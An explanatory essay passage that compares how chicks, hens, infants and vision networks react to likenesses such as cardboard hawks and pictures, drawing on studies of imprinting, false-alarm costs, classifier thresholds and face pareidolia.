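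A depth sensor measures distance directly, so it doesn't need a recognisable pattern to match between views. The PointVLA robot did not reach for pictured detergent, which suggests that this can work in practice. Two ordinary cameras are an alternative, but their accuracy falls quickly with distance. Both methods are better at showing that something is flat than that it is alive, and they would help little with the millions of single photographs that already exist.

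Yao and colleagues combined depth estimation with a broader understanding of the scene. Their program estimates depth both from one image and by matching two, and a vision-language model helps choose between the estimates in each part of the picture. On the photographs with many shiny and transparent surfaces, its error exceeded five pixels at 6.9% of points, compared with 11.8% for the best two-view method. On the flat pictures, where parallax already works, it did slightly worse than the best two-view method, at 3.6% against 2.6%. Knowing that a surface is a mirror seems to help only where parallax is misleading.

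Google DeepMind has instead tried to make networks judge similarity more like people do. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a test in which people and models pick the odd one out of three pictures. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to background colour and texture.

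The team trained a small addition to SigLIP on people's choices about only a few thousand pictures. They then used the modified model to generate millions of human-like choices about a million other pictures, and trained further models on those choices. The new models matched people's choices much more often, and were better at learning a category from a single picture and at handling unfamiliar kinds of image.

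Lampinen and Greff report no test with likenesses, and it isn't clear that the method would help. Someone choosing the odd one out among a live dog, a plush dog and a teddy bear will pick the teddy bear if they are thinking about species, but the live dog if they are thinking about what is alive. The training moved pictures of the same breed of dog closer together in the models' embeddings. If most people group the plush dog with the live one, the method could teach a network to treat a likeness and the real thing as more similar than before.

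## How alike are the chick's response and the network's?

A chick and a classifier can both respond to a cardboard hawk because little in the chick's evolution or the classifier's training penalised this response. They differ in most other ways. The chick runs when a shape expands rapidly, which a single photograph can't show. Its mistake usually does it little harm, and its fear fades if nothing happens. The classifier relies on colours, textures and contours. Its output doesn't depend on the consequences of a mistake, and it doesn't learn from seeing the same cardboard again. Birds sorting pictures are more like networks than birds fleeing are.

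### Where each response comes from

The chicks that Hébert and colleagues tested had never seen anything move overhead, so they can't have learned to run from a growing disc. Their genes must have shaped the response. But a classifier usually begins training with random weights, so its response to a picture of a hawk comes from the photographs and labels it is trained on.

Perhaps genes could also give a chick a concept of a hawk and connect fear to it. One reason to doubt this is that a brain forms most of its concepts by learning, and where it stores them depends on what the animal experiences. Genes would have to specify a connection to a concept before its location was settled. Programmers have the same problem with neural networks. Before training a network, they can't write a routine that reliably reads from its internal numbers how many trees it has detected, because they don't know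 which numbers will represent trees.

The cells that carry signals from the eye, however, are in predictable places, so genes can specify a circuit that responds to a simple pattern in those signals, such as a dark patch that grows quickly. If this argument is right, instincts have to rely on crude sensory triggers, and any likeness that supplies the trigger will set them off.

People who are blind from birth provide some evidence that caring about others does not depend on a fixed connection to the place where the brain usually stores its concept of a person. Their brains use the areas that normally process vision for other tasks, so they probably store this concept differently, yet they care about other people as much as anyone does.

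The main reply is that genes may not need to specify where in the brain a concept is represented. They could instead specify a few rough examples, and the brain could later connect fear to whichever cells respond most strongly to all of them. If the examples were ten tree-like patterns, many cells might respond to one or two, perhaps because of a patch of green, but the few that respond to all ten would probably represent trees. The examples only have to single out the concept, without defining exactly what counts as a tree.

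Imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to something it sees soon after hatching, shows how a crude trigger can lead to more precise recognition. An inborn preference for large moving things nearby is enough to attach most chicks to their mother, and they then learn to recognise her in detail. If a person is there instead, the chick may become attached to them. But a chick can see its mother directly, so imprinting doesn't show that genes can target a more abstract concept, such as danger. Nobody seems to have found a circuit that works by stored examples.

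This dispute matters little for explaining why the chick flees. A plain black disc makes it flee, and a circuit can detect expanding dark shapes without a concept of a hawk. Even the ducklings whose heart rates varied more under the hawk shape could have been responding simply to which end of the dummy came first.

### Which cues matter

A network that classifies single photographs can't use the cue that triggers the chick's response, so recognition tests are a fairer comparison. In those tests, birds and networks can work with similar pictures.

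Nasrini and Hampton (2024), in *No evidence of real‑world equivalence in chickens*, put touchscreens in a yard where four hens roamed freely. The hens saw pictures of predators, food, objects and harmless vertebrates, and earned a food pellet by pecking the correct one of four symbols. They needed about 29,000 trials on average to learn the first 80 pictures. After that, they could sort new pictures of the same kinds of things, such as another hawk or another worm, more accurately than chance.

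The next test used new kinds of animals, food and objects to see whether the hens had learned what the categories meant. They correctly chose "predator" for skunks, opossums, weasels and cats, but it was also their most common answer for herons, ducks, sheep and armadillos, which counted as harmless. They did no better than chance with the new kinds of food or objects.

In the final test, all four hens labelled fractals, which are abstract computer-generated patterns, as "food" more often than chance. Some of the fractals had fine repeated detail, like a pile of cracked corn. Three of the four hens also tended to label unfamiliar animals, such as elephants and penguins, as predators. Treating every vertebrate as a predator could be sensible caution, but caution would not explain labelling fractals as food. Nasrini and Hampton conclude that the hens had probably sorted the pictures by visual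 similarity all along.

VGG-19 made a similar mistake when it labelled outline drawings "envelope". In both cases the pictures apparently shared a surface detail with the training pictures for the wrong answer. Zhou and Firestone's objection also applies to the hens, which had no symbol for "none of these". The same hens gave alarm calls when real hawks flew over, so their performance on the screen is a poor guide to how they respond to hawks. The screen may have made the task harder because it mixes colours for human eyes, and birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see ultraviolet. Birds also tend to rely on local detail when they view a picture from close up.

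Some birds, like the older networks, give shape less weight than other cues. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* describes an experiment with artificial prey in which blue tits relied more on colour than on pattern or shape. Pattern and shape may be less reliable because they look different as distance and angle change.

Newborn chicks seem unable to learn to recognise an object without seeing surfaces. Wood and Wood (2024), in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with no solid objects. Screens on two walls showed either an object with a normal surface or a line drawing of it. The chicks imprinted on what they saw. In the second week, the researchers showed each chick its own object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the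 other, and measured which object it stayed near. In the first two experiments, the chick usually saw its own object from a new angle.

| What the chick saw in its first week | Did better than chance, raised with surfaces | Did better than chance, raised with line drawings |
|---|---|---|
| One object turning through 60 degrees | 11 of 11 | 4 of 12 |
| One object turning through 360 degrees | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
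| Four flat red shapes | 8 of 12 | 1 of 10 |

The chicks raised with line drawings had seen them for more than 100 hours. In the first two experiments they were also less attached to their object, perhaps because the drawings lacked the object's colours. The third experiment used the same red for both groups, which made the attachment equally strong, but the difference in recognition remained.

Wood and Wood's conclusion that chicks need experience with surfaces to develop object recognition is slightly too strong. A chick that spends equal time near two drawings may still be able to tell them apart, and in the first experiment the six chicks raised with a drawing of one object beat chance as a group. But the disadvantage of being raised with drawings was large and appeared three times. Older birds can do better, since pigeons recognise line drawings of objects even from new angles.

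*Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* describes simulations that gave networks the chicks' visual experience. Like the chicks, vision transformers guided by the timing of the images learned to recognise normal objects but not line drawings. Convolutional networks trained in the same way learned from both. The convolutional networks that Baker and colleagues tested did badly with outlines, but they had trained on photographs, so the cause may have been their training images rather than their design.

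Chicks and machines differed more in how they handled the setting. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella and colleagues (2024) raised chicks with a single object rotating on a single background. All the living chicks recognised the object on new backgrounds and from new viewpoints. The researchers also tested simulated chicks, which ran various learning programs in a virtual copy of the chamber. None of these succeeded, because what they learned about the object depended on its background. The programs thus depended on the setting far more than the chicks did, although critics say that chicks and networks both ignore it.

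### What a mistake costs

Running from cardboard can be the right decision. Suppose that a needless escape costs a chick 1 unit, in energy and lost feeding time, and that being caught by a hawk costs 1,000. Let *p* be the chance that the thing overhead is a real hawk. To keep the calculation simple, assume that running always saves the chick, and count only the cost of mistakes:

- expected cost of running = (1 − *p*) × 1
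- expected cost of staying = *p* × 1,000

Running is better when 1,000*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is greater than 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. More generally, the threshold is the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms from a false alarm and a miss.

The table shows the total cost for 10,000 things that pass overhead, if the chick can't tell which ones are hawks:

| Real hawks among them | Cost of always running | Cost of always staying |
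|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 9,999 | 1,000 |

With ten real hawks, a chick that always runs is wrong 999 times out of 1,000, but running is still slightly better than staying. Nesse (2018) uses the same reasoning in *The smoke detector principle* to explain why pain, vomiting and anxiety so often seem excessive. False alarms are worth tolerating when a needless response does little harm, failing to respond could be disastrous and the danger is uncertain. A chick that flees from cardboard may therefore be acting well without believing anything about hawks.

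The chick may even have detected something odd about the cardboard. In the invented kitchen where 1 in 100 hawk-shaped things is alive, a chick should run, because 1% is ten times the threshold for running. A cue that is five times as common in cutouts as in live hawks lowers the chance to 1 in 496, but the chick should still run. Only a stronger cue, such as the pale line that was 20 times as common in cutouts, brings the chance below the threshold, to 1 in 1,981. An observer who sees the chick run can't tell whether it missed the weaker cue or detected it and ran anyway.

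Nesse points out that better information reduces false alarms without making the animal less safe. But collecting it takes time. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* retells an example from Nesse and colleagues, in which an impala hears a noise behind a bush. The noise is too loud to be a mouse but not loud enough to definitely be a lion. If the impala stays to find out, it may not have time to escape.

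False alarms also become more harmful as they add up. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, which models when animals should flee, first treats the loss from fleeing as fixed but later allows the animal's energy reserves to run down. If a hungry chick loses 10 units instead of 1 by running, its threshold for fleeing rises from 1 in 1,001 to 1 in 101. Habituation may help by keeping the chick from repeatedly fleeing the same harmless thing.

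The argument that a miss is worse than a false alarm can also justify a network's response to a likeness, provided that the network's output leads to an action, a miss really is much worse, and someone has set the threshold for acting with that difference in mind. A camera that guards hens could meet these conditions if a false alarm only rang a bell. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian may meet them too. A robot that reaches for a picture of detergent doesn't, because missing a real bottle on a conveyor belt would not be disastrous.

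An ordinary classifier doesn't meet them either, because it reports the label with the highest score regardless of how much harm a mistake would do. In the kitchen example, it gave "cup" a probability of 0.721 and "hawk" 0.265, so it reported a cup. If 0.265 were the true chance of a live hawk, a hen guard that followed the chick's rule would sound the alarm, because that chance is 265 times the threshold. In this case the classifier is far less cautious than the chick. But 0.265 isn't that chance, so the guard's owner would first have to find out how often a live hawk is present when "hawk" gets such a score.

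Ordinary training penalizes a network no more for mistaking a hawk for a cup than for the reverse. In evolution, the consequences of each mistake shape the chick's response. A chick that misses a hawk may leave no descendants, while one that runs from a harmless bird loses a few seconds.

The co-founder of ZeroEyes said it was better to send the police over the clarinet than not to, which is similar to the defence of the chick's response. Missing a real gun would be terrible, but this defence works only if false alarms do little harm, and sending armed officers into a school is dangerous. It also requires the danger to be uncertain, but at Kenwood High School it no longer was once safety staff had cancelled the alert.

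### What experience changes

A chick's fear fades if a cardboard hawk keeps passing and nothing happens. But a classifier's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it gives the same photograph the same label every time. To change the label, someone has to retrain the network on new examples.

The chick's advantage is smaller than it seems, because it can lose its fear of the cardboard hawk without learning that the hawk is cardboard. If a real hawk looks the same to the chick, getting used to the cardboard one should also make it less afraid of the real one. The chick would then make fewer needless escapes but be in more danger.

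Experience can also create new mistakes. Hoverflies are harmless, but many have yellow and black stripes like a wasp's. *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry* describes experiments from 1935 in which inexperienced birds, raised in a laboratory, readily attacked bees, wasps and the flies that resemble them. After an encounter with a wasp, the birds also avoided fairly crude imitations. They rejected harmless flies because they had learned about wasps, not because they had an inborn fear of the stripes.

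These birds may have been able to tell hoverflies from wasps. According to *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, birds in the few existing tests consistently distinguished wasps from every hoverfly they saw, including some that look like accurate imitations. A bird may be able to tell them apart when it looks carefully but avoid both in practice, because a sting is much worse than a missed meal.

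Human infants can tell a real object from a picture of it before they understand what the difference means. In *Grasping the Nature of Pictures*, DeLoache and colleagues (1998) gave nine-month-olds pictures of objects. The infants touched the pictured objects as if they were real, and even tried to pick them up off the page. Babies in the United States and the Ivory Coast did the same, so the behaviour doesn't seem to depend on one kind of upbringing. By 19 months, children mostly pointed at the pictures instead.

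CLIP is in a somewhat similar position, since its embeddings contain information about likenesses that its answers don't fully use. But an infant can find out what the difference means by trying to grasp the picture and feeling only paper. Handling objects may help even earlier. *Manual exploration of objects is related to 7-month-old infants’ visual preference* (2021) tested 59 infants and found that those who explored toy blocks more by touch more strongly preferred looking at a real object over its picture. This is a correlation, so an interest in real objects could equally lead infants to handle them more. A network trained on still photographs gets no feedback from touch, which is close to Peters and Kriegeskorte's point about grasping and pulling.

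It is harder to establish what animals understand about pictures. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs by whether they contain people, and images of breast tissue by whether they are benign or malignant. Pigeons have no experience of breast cancer, so accurate sorting doesn't show that they connect a picture with the thing it depicts. Nasrini and Hampton, who review this work, also cite evidence that pigeons transfer what they learn between real objects and high-resolution pictures.

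Even a pigeon that treats a pictured object like the real one may have mistaken the picture for the object, rather than understood that the picture represents it. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to require one response to the object and a different one to its picture. The likeness claim about networks needs the same kind of test.

Adults make a brief version of the mistake when they see a face in an object. Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, showed 22 people 96 photographs for a fifth of a second each while magnetic sensors recorded their brain activity. A third showed human faces, a third objects with an illusory face, and a third similar objects without one. The participants only had to judge which way each picture was tilted, so the task didn't encourage them to look for faces.

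The researchers then compared the patterns of brain activity. About 160 milliseconds after a picture appeared, illusory faces produced a pattern more like the one for human faces than the matching objects did. By about 250 milliseconds, illusory faces and ordinary objects produced similar patterns. Wardle and colleagues suggest that a fast detector responds to anything roughly like a face, which causes false alarms, and that later processing corrects the mistakes. The fast detector fits Nesse's principle.

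The timing is still uncertain. *Dynamic brain communication underwriting face pareidolia* found no early difference between pictures that looked to people like faces and pictures that did not. That study measured rapid rhythms in brain activity, which may explain part of the disagreement.

People still see the face after the correction, when their brain activity has come to resemble the response to an ordinary object. A classifier's later layers could perhaps make a similar correction, but ImageNet's labels would provide no way to indicate it in the output.
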